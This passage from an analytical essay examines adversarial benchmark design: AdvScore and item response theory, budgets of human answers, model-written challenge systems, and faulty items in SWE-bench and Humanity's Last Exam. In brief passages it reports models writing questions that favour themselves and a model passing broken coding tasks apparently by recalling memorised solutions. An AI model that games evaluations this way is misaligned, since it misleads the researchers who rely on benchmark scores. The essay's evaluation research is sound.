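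Repeated testing also biases the score. Suppose the writer tests five versions of a question that are equally easy for people, with ten answers each, and keeps the one with the highest human success rate. If the true rate is 50% for each version, the chosen version's measured rate will be about 18 percentage points too high on average, because the writer picked the luckiest result. The final score should therefore come from people whose answers did not influence the choice.

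Errors of this kind mostly cancel out across a batch. AdvQA's five writers averaged 36 surviving questions each. With ten answers per question, each writer would have 360 answers, which reduces the error in the humans' average success rate to about 2.6 points (somewhat more in practice, because the same people answer many of the questions). So AdvQA's actual budget was far too small for precise feedback on single drafts, but it might have been enough to give each writer feedback on their recent questions as a group. It might also have been enough to compare tactics such as multi-step reasoning and negation, if writers used each often enough.

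### Ways to need fewer people

Software could predict a draft question's parameters from its wording and then update them as answers arrive. CAIMIRA, the five-skill model in the previous section, already calculates some of a question's parameters from its text. A prediction of difficulty with a typical error of 0.63 would be as informative as ten human answers at γ = 1 and p = 0.5. Combining it with ten real answers would reduce the error to 0.45.

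As with CAIMIRA, the drawback is that similar texts get similar predictions, even though a small change, such as adding "the US state of" to a question about Georgia, can remove an ambiguity. Writers could also learn which phrases raise the predicted score, whether or not those phrases make the question easier for people.

To generate a question at a target difficulty, BenchFill searches for up to eight rounds. In each round, a language model takes the four questions closest to the target and writes four new versions of each. On a difficulty scale from 0 to 1, the chosen questions missed their targets by 0.005 on average, compared with 0.048 for a baseline with the same budget. BenchFill seems to have measured these misses with the same difficulty estimates it used to choose the questions, so the true misses are probably larger.

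BenchFill can measure so many drafts because it is easy to collect answers from models. Twelve models with 32 attempts each produce 384 answers to one question. People only check the final questions for quality and correctness, so the results don't show how difficult the questions are for people.

An adaptive test chooses each question based on how the answerer has done so far. It starts with a guess at the answerer's skill, asks the question that is most informative at that level, updates the guess, and repeats. Fluid Benchmarking, a 2025 method by Hofmann and colleagues, uses this approach to measure what language models can do. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) extended it to six safety benchmarks, where a "correct" answer is a safe one.

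Choosing questions adaptively can greatly reduce the number needed. AIR-Bench 2024 has 5,694 prompts, but six adaptively chosen prompts per model were enough to rank ten held-out models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Adaptive selection did worse than random selection on SafetyBench, where about 3,000 adaptively chosen questions gave a correlation of 0.82 and the same number of random ones gave 0.97. On HarmBench, the two methods worked about equally well.

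Adaptive testing reduces the number of questions each person has to answer, but a draft question needs answers from many people. It also relies on questions with known parameters, which a draft does not have. It could still help at the start of the live procedure by quickly placing new people on the skill scale. The same principle could be used to match people to drafts, since an answer from someone with a 50% chance of success provides about five times as much information about difficulty as one from someone with a 95% chance. But the figure of 100 answers already assumes perfect matching, so matching would not lower it.

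If language models entirely replace the people who test draft questions, they may share the weaknesses that the writer is looking for. Suppose a question depends on a joke that most people understand and most models don't. A model asked to answer like an average person will probably miss the joke too. The question then looks hard for everyone, and the writer discards a good adversarial question.

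We also can't assume that a difficulty scale derived from models holds for people. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that IRT parameters describe how questions behave for the models in a study and are not fixed properties of the questions. It would be safer to use stand-ins to decide which drafts people should answer first, which is close to what Sung and colleagues suggest. The organisers could also send a random tenth of all drafts to people, whatever the stand-ins predict, to find out how often the predictions are wrong.

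### Systems in which models write the questions

Several live systems avoid the shortage of human answers by leaving people out. *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025) introduces a system in which language models write short programs and ask each other what the programs will output. Running the program gives the right answer, so SKATE doesn't need a judge. Each model tries to set one question per round for 50 rounds, and all the models answer it, including its author. Each question has to be sufficiently different from the model's earlier ones.

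SKATE asks each model the same question repeatedly, with different sets of wrong options, until the standard error of its success rate is below 0.05. For a model with a 50% chance of success, that takes about 100 attempts, the same number as in the human calculation above. Unlike a person, a model can make 100 attempts at the same question in a single sitting.

Gould and colleagues ran the game with six models, and Claude Sonnet 4 finished well ahead. Questions written by four weaker models were enough to separate Sonnet 4 from Sonnet 3.5, so a question writer doesn't have to be as capable as the models it tests. The models could also write questions that favored themselves. Four of the six each outscored all their rivals on the questions they had written and could usually answer. Showing the models more of the game's history had little effect on the rankings.

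*LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gave the models a wider choice of subjects, from mathematics to the humanities. One model writes a question for another, with a reference answer and a way to check it. Three other models judge whether the question is sound, and the opponent receives it only if all three agree that it is. The question writer then learns the result and can use it to plan the next question.

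In 3,600 rounds among ten models, the judges rejected about 16% of the questions, and about 10% of rounds exposed a mistake by the opponent. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 91.3% of the accepted questions it received correctly, but the judges rejected 30% of the questions it wrote, the highest rate of any model. Common faults included calculations that contradicted the reference answer and code whose output depended on an unspecified software version. Answering questions well and writing them well seem to be partly separate skills, so an automated writer's questions need their own checks.

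LivingArena's question writers did respond to feedback. After exposing a mistake, they stayed with the same subject 20.2% of the time, compared with 4.0% after a correct answer. Models that had made a mistake in a subject also failed 18.3% of later questions on it from other writers, compared with 3.6% for models without an earlier mistake. Chen and colleagues interpret this as evidence that particular models have persistent weaknesses. But part of the difference is probably due to overall ability, since the models' accuracy ranged from 64.7% to 98.6% and a weak model will tend to fail repeatedly in any hard subject.

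ZeroSumEval (Alyahya and colleagues, 2025) is less open-ended. According to Gould and colleagues, models compete in seven fixed types of game designed by people, so it compares models live but is less useful for writing new benchmark questions.

None of these three systems measures whether the challenges are easy for people. The ideal SKATE question is one that its writer answers correctly and its rivals get wrong, so the writer takes the role that skilled humans have in AdvScore. A long program whose output only one model can predict would qualify, even if hardly any person could predict it. Gould and colleagues also note that all the models in a game might share a blind spot. None of them could then both write and answer a question that exposes it, although people might find the question easy.

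Another problem is that LivingArena's judges are models, and Chen and colleagues have not yet had experts audit the judges' decisions across subjects. If all three judges accept a wrong reference answer, the system can record a correct answer as a mistake.

People could answer the questions afterwards to supply the missing half of the comparison. LivingArena's 3,600 rounds produced roughly 360 questions that exposed a mistake. Collecting ten human answers to each would mean about 3,600 answers, twice AdvQA's total. Many of these questions might also be hard for people, but nobody would have spent time answering the thousands that the opponents got right.

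### Collecting human answers in a quiz

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor and colleagues used a trivia tournament as a more enjoyable way to get skilled human answers. They adopted the AdvScore paper's approach to writing questions, but targeted the weaknesses of both people and AI systems. People tend to struggle with precise facts and links between distant subjects, while AI systems struggle with indirect references and reasoning that depends on culture. Each game had a theme, such as music or spatial reasoning.

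On the three-part bonus questions, a team of up to three people agreed on an answer before seeing any suggestions from its two AI teammates. The team then gave a final answer, which was the one that counted. Gor and colleagues wanted to measure how people use AI advice, but the first answer also provides the data needed to compute AdvScore live, because it records skilled people's unaided attempt at a question that AI systems are answering at the same time.

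The 24 games produced 1,440 of these decisions on 420 bonus parts, or about 3.4 team answers for each part. If teams have an even chance of answering a part correctly, the standard error in the human success rate for that part is about 27 percentage points. Gor and colleagues label each question as balanced, harder for humans, harder for AI or harder for both. With so few answers, many of the labels could easily change after another game. Teams also set a higher human standard than people answering alone would.

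The same data are much more useful for comparing themes. At 60 bonus parts per game, the 420 parts make up seven sets of questions, with about 206 team answers each. The error in each set's human success rate is about 3.5 points, or somewhat more because only nine teams supplied all the answers. That would be precise enough for the writers to learn, between tournaments, whether their music questions had a larger human advantage than their spatial ones.

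## Does keeping the questions that models fail make a better benchmark?

The cheapest way to make a benchmark harder is to run a model on a large set of questions and keep the ones it fails. This avoids the main expense of a live AdvScore, which is collecting new human answers. But a model may fail a question because the answer key is wrong, because of chance, or because of a quirk that other models don't share. A benchmark built from failures includes these questions along with the ones that reveal real weaknesses.

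### Faulty questions pile up among the failures

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer key. A model answers 90% of the sound questions correctly and gets no credit on any of the faulty ones. It fails 90 sound questions and 100 faulty ones, so 53% of its 190 failures are faulty, compared with 10% of the original set. If a fraction f of the questions are faulty and the model's accuracy on the sound ones is a, the faulty share of its failures is

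f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − a))

| Accuracy on sound questions | Sound questions failed | Faulty share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 360 | 22% |
| 80% | 180 | 36% |
| 90% | 90 | 53% |
| 99% | 9 | 92% |

The method therefore becomes less effective as models improve. A stronger model fails fewer sound questions but is still marked wrong when the answer key is wrong, so questions with wrong keys make up a larger share of those kept.

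Other faults make a question less likely to be kept. If a question's marking scheme is so lenient that wrong answers pass, models will tend to pass, and a filter that keeps only failures will discard the question.

### Bad luck and private quirks

Suppose instead that all 1,000 questions are sound, and that a model has an 80% chance of answering each one correctly on any attempt. It will fail about 200 of them. If we give it those 200 again, it will answer about 160 correctly, as it would on any other 200 questions. The selected questions therefore don't reveal a weakness, even though the model scored 0% on them the first time.

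Retesting removes most of these chance failures, but it raises the share of faulty questions among those kept. In the earlier example, the model failed 90 sound questions and 100 faulty ones. If all 90 failures on sound questions were bad luck, the model would fail only 9 of those questions on a second attempt, but it would fail all 100 faulty ones again. The faulty share would rise from 53% to 92%.

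Stable mistakes cause a different problem. If a model fails the same 200 of the original 1,000 questions every time, it will always score 0% on a new benchmark made of those 200. A second model that also fails 200 of the original questions, but shares only half of those failures with the first, will score 50%. The two models are equally good, but their scores differ by 50 points because the new benchmark keeps only the questions the first model failed.

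### Filtering with 18 models

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured how much the choice of model matters. They used AFLite, an algorithm that removes easy examples from a dataset with the help of an "adversary" model. The adversary turns each example into a list of numbers. AFLite then trains many weak classifiers on random subsets of these lists and tests them on examples they haven't seen. If enough classifiers label an example correctly, AFLite removes it. AFLite repeats this process until a round removes only a few examples.

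The original algorithm filters a whole dataset before anyone splits it into training and test data. Phang and colleagues instead trained the weak classifiers only on training examples, then applied the same removal rule to a separate evaluation set. They used 18 language models with 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters as adversaries, and tested fully trained versions of all 18 on each filtered set. In two of their four datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

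The filter made the tests harder. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but when the strongest model was the adversary, no model scored above 45% on the remaining examples, where guessing would give about 33%. Scores on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA fell less, and most models stayed far above chance.

The rankings changed too, and they depended on which model had been the adversary. On MNLI and SNLI, filtering with strong adversaries greatly distorted the ranking. On the other two datasets, better models still tended to rank higher, though not in a consistent order. Phang and colleagues suggest that some of this may be noise, since models scoring near chance will change places by luck. On MNLI and SNLI, the strongest adversaries left all 18 models between about 35% and 45%, so adjacent models were roughly 0.6 points apart on average. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score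 near 40% has a standard error of 1.5 points, so many adjacent models would swap places on a new sample.

Noise can't explain why models fell in the rankings on tests they had helped to filter. They usually fell several places and never rose, though the weakest models had no room to fall. The tested models and the adversaries were separately trained copies that shared only a pretrained base, so a company that filters with its current model could put its next one at a disadvantage.

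Phang and colleagues also examined how much annotators agreed on the answers. Five crowdworkers had labelled each MNLI and SNLI evaluation example, and at least three had to agree before it entered the dataset. Agreement on the examples that survived the filter was lower when the adversary was stronger, while agreement stayed high on the examples that AFLite removed in its first round. The surviving examples could be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. But the pattern is what we would expect if faulty and disputed questions are concentrated among those that models fail.

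A smaller comparison covered two datasets that people wrote with a model in the loop. For ANLI, which asks the same kind of question as MNLI, writers tried to fool BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the second and third. About half of the tested models performed at chance on the first round, and almost all except the largest DeBERTa models did on the later rounds. RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance on both rounds that targeted it. Random guessing would have scored higher, so its low scores are partly a result of keeping the questions it failed.

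AdversarialQA, a reading-comprehension dataset with three separate adversaries, gave similar but less dramatic results. All the models did worse as the adversaries got stronger, and better models still tended to score higher. Only two of the tested models had also been adversaries in these datasets, so Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about human-written questions.

### Bowman and Dahl's objection

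Bowman and Dahl (2021) think the whole approach is a mistake. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, they argue that collecting questions that current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. They apply this to both automatic filters and platforms such as Dynabench.

One of their worries is that adversarial leaderboards can create a bad incentive. A new model can reach the top by making different mistakes from the adversary, even if it doesn't make fewer, because the test contains few of the questions that would expose its new mistakes. A developer could even aim for this, for example by avoiding the adversary's training data. The equally good rival in the earlier example would look like a breakthrough because of its undeserved 50%.

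Keeping only the questions that an adversary model fails may also reduce a benchmark's coverage. If the adversary has already mastered a necessary skill, the filter removes the questions that test it, and a later model could lose that skill without any effect on its score.

Bowman and Dahl would rather fix ordinary benchmarks. They want tests that cover the full range of a task, have reliable labels, contain enough questions to detect real differences, and discourage socially biased models. Such tests get more expensive to build as models improve. Raising accuracy from 98% to 98.1% removes a twentieth of a model's errors, just as raising it from 80% to 81% does, but the smaller gain takes about a hundred times as many questions to detect. By their optimistic estimate, labelling 500,000 simple examples ten times each would cost over $1 million.

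Faulty questions affect ordinary benchmarks too. If a model scores 98% on a test where 1% of the answer keys are wrong, half of its apparent errors may be errors in the key. But the test also includes the 98% of questions that the model was marked correct on, so faulty questions can't determine the whole score.

The Dynabench paper, published the same year, addresses several of Bowman and Dahl's concerns without mentioning their work. Kiela and colleagues accept that adversarial collection may produce unnatural questions, and recommend testing on a mixture of adversarial and ordinary ones. They care more about worst-case performance than the average, since systems in critical roles have to handle the worst cases. To stop models from losing old skills, they would keep testing on every earlier round and on good static tests. This reasonably addresses the worry about coverage if the static tests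 are broad enough.

To reduce the dependence on one adversary, they suggest putting several models with different architectures in the loop. They concede that nobody can account for future models, but hope that a varied group of good models will be a fair approximation. They add in a footnote that ANLI's results did not differ dramatically across models, so the dependence may not be a big problem yet. That looks too optimistic, because RoBERTa-Large scored below chance on two of the three rounds.

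Using several models should reduce the influence of any one model's quirks, but, like retesting, it can raise the share of faulty questions. Suppose we start with 900 sound questions and 100 faulty ones, and keep only those that two models both fail. If each model gets 90% of the sound questions right, the models' mistakes on them are independent, and both models fail every faulty question, we keep only 9 sound questions and all 100 faulty ones. Real models share many mistakes, so the true effect would be smaller.

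The quality of the benchmark then depends mostly on human checking of the kind Dynabench uses. Even if checkers remove 90 of the 100 faulty questions and keep all 9 sound ones, 10 of the 19 remaining questions are faulty.

Cost is another objection. Kiela and colleagues put the average price of an ANLI example at about $1.00, compared with $0.50 for a validated SNLI example and $0.64 for MNLI. They hope that adversarial datasets will last long enough as benchmarks to justify the extra cost.

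Bowman and Dahl suggest using adversarial methods differently, in occasional competitions held alongside regular testing on an ordinary benchmark. These competitions would compare how hard it is to find valid questions that fool each of several systems. Each system would be tested on its own adversarial questions, so no system's mistakes would be left out.

### Faults in two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a bug or missing feature and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change is correct. Three experts reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release in 2024.

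By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and OpenAI, which had released the benchmark, wanted to know whether the cause was the models or the problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

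The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that required implementation details the description did not specify. In one problem, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that gives the function any other name fails. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

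The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the full benchmark. If the other 362 problems were all sound, selecting the ones o3 struggled with raised the faulty share from 16% to 59%. OpenAI did not audit those 362, and any faults among them would make the increase smaller. Still, a problem whose tests reject correct solutions is hard to solve consistently, so most problems with this fault are probably among the 138. With 64 runs, it is also unlikely that many problems were selected because of one unlucky attempt.

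A model can pass a faulty problem if it remembers the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, and the software version that had introduced it. A benchmark made only of such problems would favour models that had seen the answers.

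OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, and retracts the recommendation. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249.

The best pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If nobody could pass the 200 tasks that the first review called broken, the highest possible score would be 72.6%, so models must have passed at least about 50 of them. Some had tests that accepted incomplete solutions, which the engineers named as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark. On other tasks, models may have guessed or remembered the missing details. Passes need checking too, because an audit of failures alone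 would miss the lenient tests.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a closer test of keeping the questions that models fail, because its organisers screened submitted questions against models. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) presented it as a set of 2,500 expert-written questions from many fields.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, audited the 321 chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam that had no images. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Ríos links the errors to the way the organisers selected questions. Expert reviewers also spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's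 Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the exam, later did its own check and found an error rate of 18%.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger audit by researchers at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. It combined expert review with repeated attempts by several models. The researchers accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions as released, revised 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689, often because the question needed expertise they didn't have. Some revisions may have fixed only the explanation that comes with an answer, so the share of faulty questions may be lower than the 73% that were revised or left unsettled.

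Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam. On questions whose wording or official answer had been wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. If those questions produced the whole improvement, they made up roughly a sixth to a third of the exam, which fits the two earlier estimates. But Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as some of the evidence for their revisions, so part of the gain could come from changing official answers to ones that models tend to give.

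None of these audits included the questions that the screening had rejected, so we can't tell from them how much of the error rate comes from the screening. The formula gives a rough idea. If 10% of submissions had been faulty and models had answered three quarters of the sound ones correctly, 31% of the questions that passed the screen would be faulty. If models had answered only one in ten of the sound ones correctly, the figure would be 11%, and most of the error rate would come from the writing and review.

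### Finding the faulty questions

Reviewing every question by hand is slow. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) proposes a score that helps reviewers decide which questions to check first, using only a table of right and wrong answers. The score is based on the idea that if two questions measure the same ability, answerers who get one right should tend to get the other right.

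For each pair of questions, the method finds the best rule for predicting results on one question from results on the other. The rule can never predict a worse result on the second question from a better result on the first. The method then calculates R², the share of the variation that the rule explains, and adds a plus or minus sign to show the direction of the association. For right-or-wrong answers, this is close to a squared correlation. A question's score is its average signed R² with all the other questions. Human reviewers check the questions with low scores first.

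Hardy and colleagues tested this "signed isotonic R²" on benchmarks in which earlier studies had identified bad questions. The table gives the probability that each method ranks a random bad question as more suspicious than a random good one. Ranking the questions at random would score 0.50.

| Ranking method | HS Math | GSM8K | MMLU (five subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed isotonic R² | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
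| IRT discrimination (γ) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| IRT difficulty (θ) | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The last row is probably the most direct evidence that faulty questions are more common among the questions models fail. If harder questions were scored as more suspicious, which seems likely, a bad question was harder than a good one about 67% to 76% of the time. Difficulty is therefore a moderately good sign that a question is bad, and keeping the hardest questions raises the share of bad ones.

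Discrimination does better, which supports AdvScore's use of it, although it did much worse than the new score on HS Math. These results may slightly overstate how well all the statistical methods work, because some of the original labels came from statistical flags rather than expert review.

The method has two limitations for an adversarial benchmark. First, if every model fails a question, the answers don't vary and the score carries no information, but a filter for failures is most likely to keep these questions. Second, the method treats all answerers as one population. Hardy and colleagues state that it doesn't detect questions that work badly for only one group, so it can't distinguish a question with a wrong answer key from a sound question that is especially hard for models.

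### What human answers can fix

Human answers usually make that distinction possible. Suppose the answer key for "What U.S. state has Atlanta as its capital?" lists Alabama. Skilled people and models will both be marked wrong, so the raw gap and AdvScore should both be close to zero.

Detecting a wrong answer key takes far fewer people than measuring difficulty precisely. If skilled people have a 70% chance of answering a sound question correctly, the chance that three in a row will fail is under 3%, so three failures suggest that the key is wrong. This does not work for questions like those in Humanity's Last Exam. When even a well-educated person has only a 5% chance of answering correctly, ten failures in a row are more likely than not, and we learn almost nothing about the key from them.

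Human answers also don't reveal faults that favour people. If the key for "What is a capital of Georgia?" accepts only Atlanta and all the players are American, they may all answer Atlanta while some models answer Tbilisi. The question looks ideal, and AdvScore's penalty for disagreement can't help because the experts agree. Sung and colleagues leave another possible safeguard to future work, an IRT quantity called feasibility that caps the chance of a correct answer, however skilled the answerer, but it would not catch this question either.

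Identifying questions that models failed by chance requires more attempts by models, not more human participants. AdvScore pools the answers of several models, so one unlucky answer counts for less than it would in a filter based on a single model. As with human answers, the final score should come from new attempts that weren't used to choose the questions.

Human answers don't remove the bias against the model used to select the questions. If writers target a weakness that only one model has, the comparison between that model and other models will be unfair even if people find all the questions easy. This should be a small problem for the published AdvQA scores, because the writers got feedback from only one of the ten scored systems. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and never measuring a dataset's difficulty with the model used to select its questions.

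Models may soon learn to answer even sound, fairly chosen questions that they once failed. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, and people can solve all of them. When it came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. By September, the best score under the foundation's standard test conditions was 62.7%.

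## How could the score be used in training?

Sung and colleagues propose integrating AdvScore into model training without naming a method, so any concrete version is a reconstruction. The score could enter training in at least five ways:

1. **Filtering.** Train only on questions whose score is above a threshold.
2. **Weighting.** Train on every question, but let high-scoring ones count for more.
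3. **Ordering.** Choose questions at each stage by their difficulty relative to the model's current skill.
4. **Generating.** Reward a second model for writing questions with high scores.
5. **Choosing a checkpoint.** Save copies of the model during training and use the dataset's score to pick one.

Researchers have tested close relatives of ordering and generating, but with measures that involve no human answers.

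All five need a small change to the published formula, in which β_M is the average skill of the above-average models in a study. During training only one model matters, so β_M would be that model's own skill.

### Why the score can't be the loss

A model learns by reducing its loss, a number that gets smaller as its answers improve. For a question with a known answer, the usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that answer. Slightly changing any of the model's weights slightly changes p, so the training software can calculate which way to adjust each weight.

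AdvScore has no such link to the weights because it comes from a separate IRT fit to recorded answers. If an update improves the model, every score stays the same until the model answers some questions again and someone refits its skill. Even then, a small improvement may not change the scores, because the fit only uses whether each answer was right or wrong.

Reinforcement learning, which reinforces whatever a model did to earn a reward, doesn't need a reward with this kind of link. It could therefore reward the model for lowering the dataset's AdvScore, since a lower score means the model is catching up with people. But this would reduce hundreds of graded answers to one number. Rewarding each correct answer separately provides much more information about what to improve.

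Updating the scores during training takes less work than computing them the first time. People's answers to a fixed set of questions can be reused as the model improves. If the organisers freeze each question's θ and γ, they only need to collect new answers from the model and search for one number, β_M.

### Filtering and weighting

A filter keeps question j if AdvScore_j exceeds some threshold τ, and the model then trains as usual on the questions that were kept. The organisers would recompute β_M and all the scores after each round of training.

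A fixed threshold eventually removes every question as the model improves. If skilled humans have a skill of 1 and γ = 2, no question can score above 0.3 once the model's skill passes about 0.68, even if the experts never disagree. At that point the model would still fail more than half of the questions with a difficulty of 0.84, so it would run out of training questions while it still had much to learn.

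Weighting is more gradual. If ℓ_j is the model's loss on question j, the weighted loss is

L = Σ_j w_j ℓ_j / Σ_j w_j, with w_j = max(0, AdvScore_j)

The maximum prevents negative weights, which would train the model to get questions wrong. Suppose the skilled humans have a skill of 1 and the experts never disagree. Question A has a difficulty of 0.5 and question B a difficulty of 1.5, both with γ = 2. Question C is vague, with a difficulty of 0.5 and γ = 0.3.

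| Model's skill | | A (medium) | B (hard) | C (vague) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | AdvScore | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| | Share of weight | 63% | 30% | 7% |
| 0.8 | AdvScore | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| | Share of weight | 51% | 43% | 6% |
| 1.5 | AdvScore | −0.28 | −0.43 | −0.05 |
| | Share of weight | none | none | none |

At first this works quite well. The vague question gets little weight, and as the model improves, some weight moves from A to B. But the model's loss is also larger on B. If we use the fitted chance of a correct answer as p in the loss, B's share of the weighted loss rises from 51% to 72%. Only 27% of the skilled humans would answer B correctly, so the training would come to depend mostly on a question that isn't adversarial by Sung and colleagues' definition.

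Dividing by the total weight also keeps the falling scores from shrinking the updates as the model improves. The three scores add up to 1.37 at first and 0.31 later, so without the division, the updates would shrink by more than three quarters, on top of the effect of lower losses.

When the model's skill reaches 1.5, all three weights are zero, so there is nothing left to train on even though the model still gets B wrong half the time. The sign changes for all the questions in a dataset at once, so Bamboogle and FM2 would already have been useless for training the better models of 2022.

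Trying to fix this with weights that are always positive can favor vague questions. With w_j = exp(AdvScore_j/0.2) and a skill of 1.5, C, the vague question, gets 69% of the weight because its score is closest to zero. A filter that keeps the top third of the questions would also favor C, keeping only that question.

The per-question shift Δ from the discussion of differential item functioning would be a better fix, because it lets some questions keep positive scores. But the organisers would have to keep re-estimating Δ for each question from the model's new answers, which takes much more work than updating one skill.

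Both methods also need many more scored questions than anyone has. AdvQA has 182. MNLI, the sentence-pair task described earlier, has about 353,000 training examples in the split that some of the experiments below used, and getting ten human answers to each would mean collecting about 3.5 million answers.

### Ordering questions by difficulty

Curriculum learning means training on easy examples first and adding harder ones later. Designers often use rough signs of difficulty, such as sentence length, and a fixed timetable. Lalor and Yu (2020), in *Dynamic Data Selection for Curriculum Learning via Ability Estimation*, replaced both with IRT. Their method has two stages:

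1. Before training, a crowd of neural networks answers every training question. The networks differ in skill because each one learned from a different sample of the data, with some labels deliberately wrong. A one-parameter IRT fit then gives each question a difficulty θ.
2. At the start of every epoch (a pass through the selected training data), the current model answers the questions, and a fit with the difficulties held fixed gives its skill β. The model trains on the questions with θ ≤ β, which are the ones it has at least a 50% chance of answering correctly.

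The training set can shrink as well as grow. If hard questions make the model worse, its estimated skill falls and the next epoch is easier.

Lalor and Yu tested this on six language tasks from GLUE. With an LSTM, an older kind of network that started from random weights, their method was the most accurate on five of the six, usually by about a point over ordinary training. With BERT, which was already trained on general text, it was the most accurate on only two. A fixed schedule that used the IRT difficulties was best on the other four, so the difficulty estimates seem to have helped more reliably than tracking the model's skill. On most tasks, the IRT difficulties had almost no correlation with sentence length, so sentence length, the usual shortcut, was probably a poor measure of difficulty.

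Meng, Zeng and colleagues, including Lalor and Yu, developed a successor method in *A Psychology-based Unified Dynamic Framework for Curriculum Learning* (2024), using a crowd of stronger pretrained models. They found that a new model's skill can be so low that hardly any questions qualify, so it learns little and its skill never rises. To fix this, they add 0.1 to the skill estimate whenever it has failed to improve for two epochs. On the same six tasks, average accuracy rose by about one point for each of three models, and average training time fell by about half (from 179 to 97 minutes for DeBERTaV3). These times probably exclude the time needed to run the crowd, which Meng and colleagues count as a one-off.

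A version of the method for AdvScore would estimate each question's difficulty, θ, from the answers of people and models together. It would then train the model on questions with θ ≤ β_M + c, where β_M is the model's skill and c sets how far a question's difficulty may exceed that skill. Only β_M would need to be re-estimated each epoch, and both teams got good enough estimates from 1,000 questions. But they used training questions, to keep the validation data out of the process. If the model has memorised those questions, the estimate of its skill will be too high and the method will add harder questions too soon.

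Training first on the questions with the highest AdvScore would also conflict with these curricula. AdvScore is highest for questions whose difficulty is halfway between the model's skill and the humans', so these questions are above the model's level whenever the humans are more skilled. When the model in the worked example had a skill of 0, Lalor and Yu's rule would have excluded all three questions, including the one with the highest AdvScore.

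### Aiming for a 50% success rate

Recent work on reinforcement learning favours questions that the model gets right about half the time. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, the model attempts each question several times, and training reinforces the attempts that did better than the group's average. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from that question. With eight attempts, this happens less than 1% of the time when the model's chance of success is 50%, but 43% of the time when it is 90%.

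Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection*, proved a more general version of this. Under mild assumptions, the expected squared size of the update from a question with success rate p and G attempts is proportional to

p(1 − p)(1 − 1/G)

This is largest at p = 0.5. The same factor, p(1 − p), appears in the item information from IRT, so for a given γ, the questions that give the most information about a model's skill are also the ones it can learn most from under GRPO.

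AdvScore is highest at the halfway point. If people are one unit of skill ahead of the model and γ = 2, the model has a 27% chance of answering the highest-scoring question correctly, and the training signal is 79% of its maximum. If people are three units ahead, the model's chance is under 5% and the signal is 18% of its maximum. High-scoring questions are therefore poor training material for a model that is far behind people.

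Sun, Shen and colleagues avoid making eight attempts at every question by testing the model on a random reference set of 256. They predict the model's failure rate d on each remaining question from that question's similarity to the reference questions, then select questions with probability proportional to exp(−|d − 0.5|/τ), where τ now sets how strict the selection is. Across six combinations of model and mathematics dataset, training took 23% to 62% less time to match the performance of ordinary GRPO. Some of the time saved came from reusing the model's recent attempts.

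Selecting questions by failure rate seems mainly to speed up training. *DARE* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to select questions whose estimated failure rate is 50%. After training, a small mathematics model scored 67.4% on a 500-problem test with random selection and between 67.9% and 69.8% with the targeted methods. The standard error of each score is about two points, so these differences could easily be noise.

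Zhou and colleagues also measured how quickly difficulty estimates go out of date. Estimates from the existing methods differed from the model's current failure rate by more than 25 percentage points on average, while two fresh measurements differed from each other by about 17. The errors started to grow after roughly 40 training steps. An AdvScore computed only once, before training, would also go out of date.

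Their own method selects questions with probability proportional to a power of d(1 − d). Easy and hard questions still appear occasionally, which reduces the risk that the model loses easy skills. A similar rule would be safer for AdvScore than a hard threshold.

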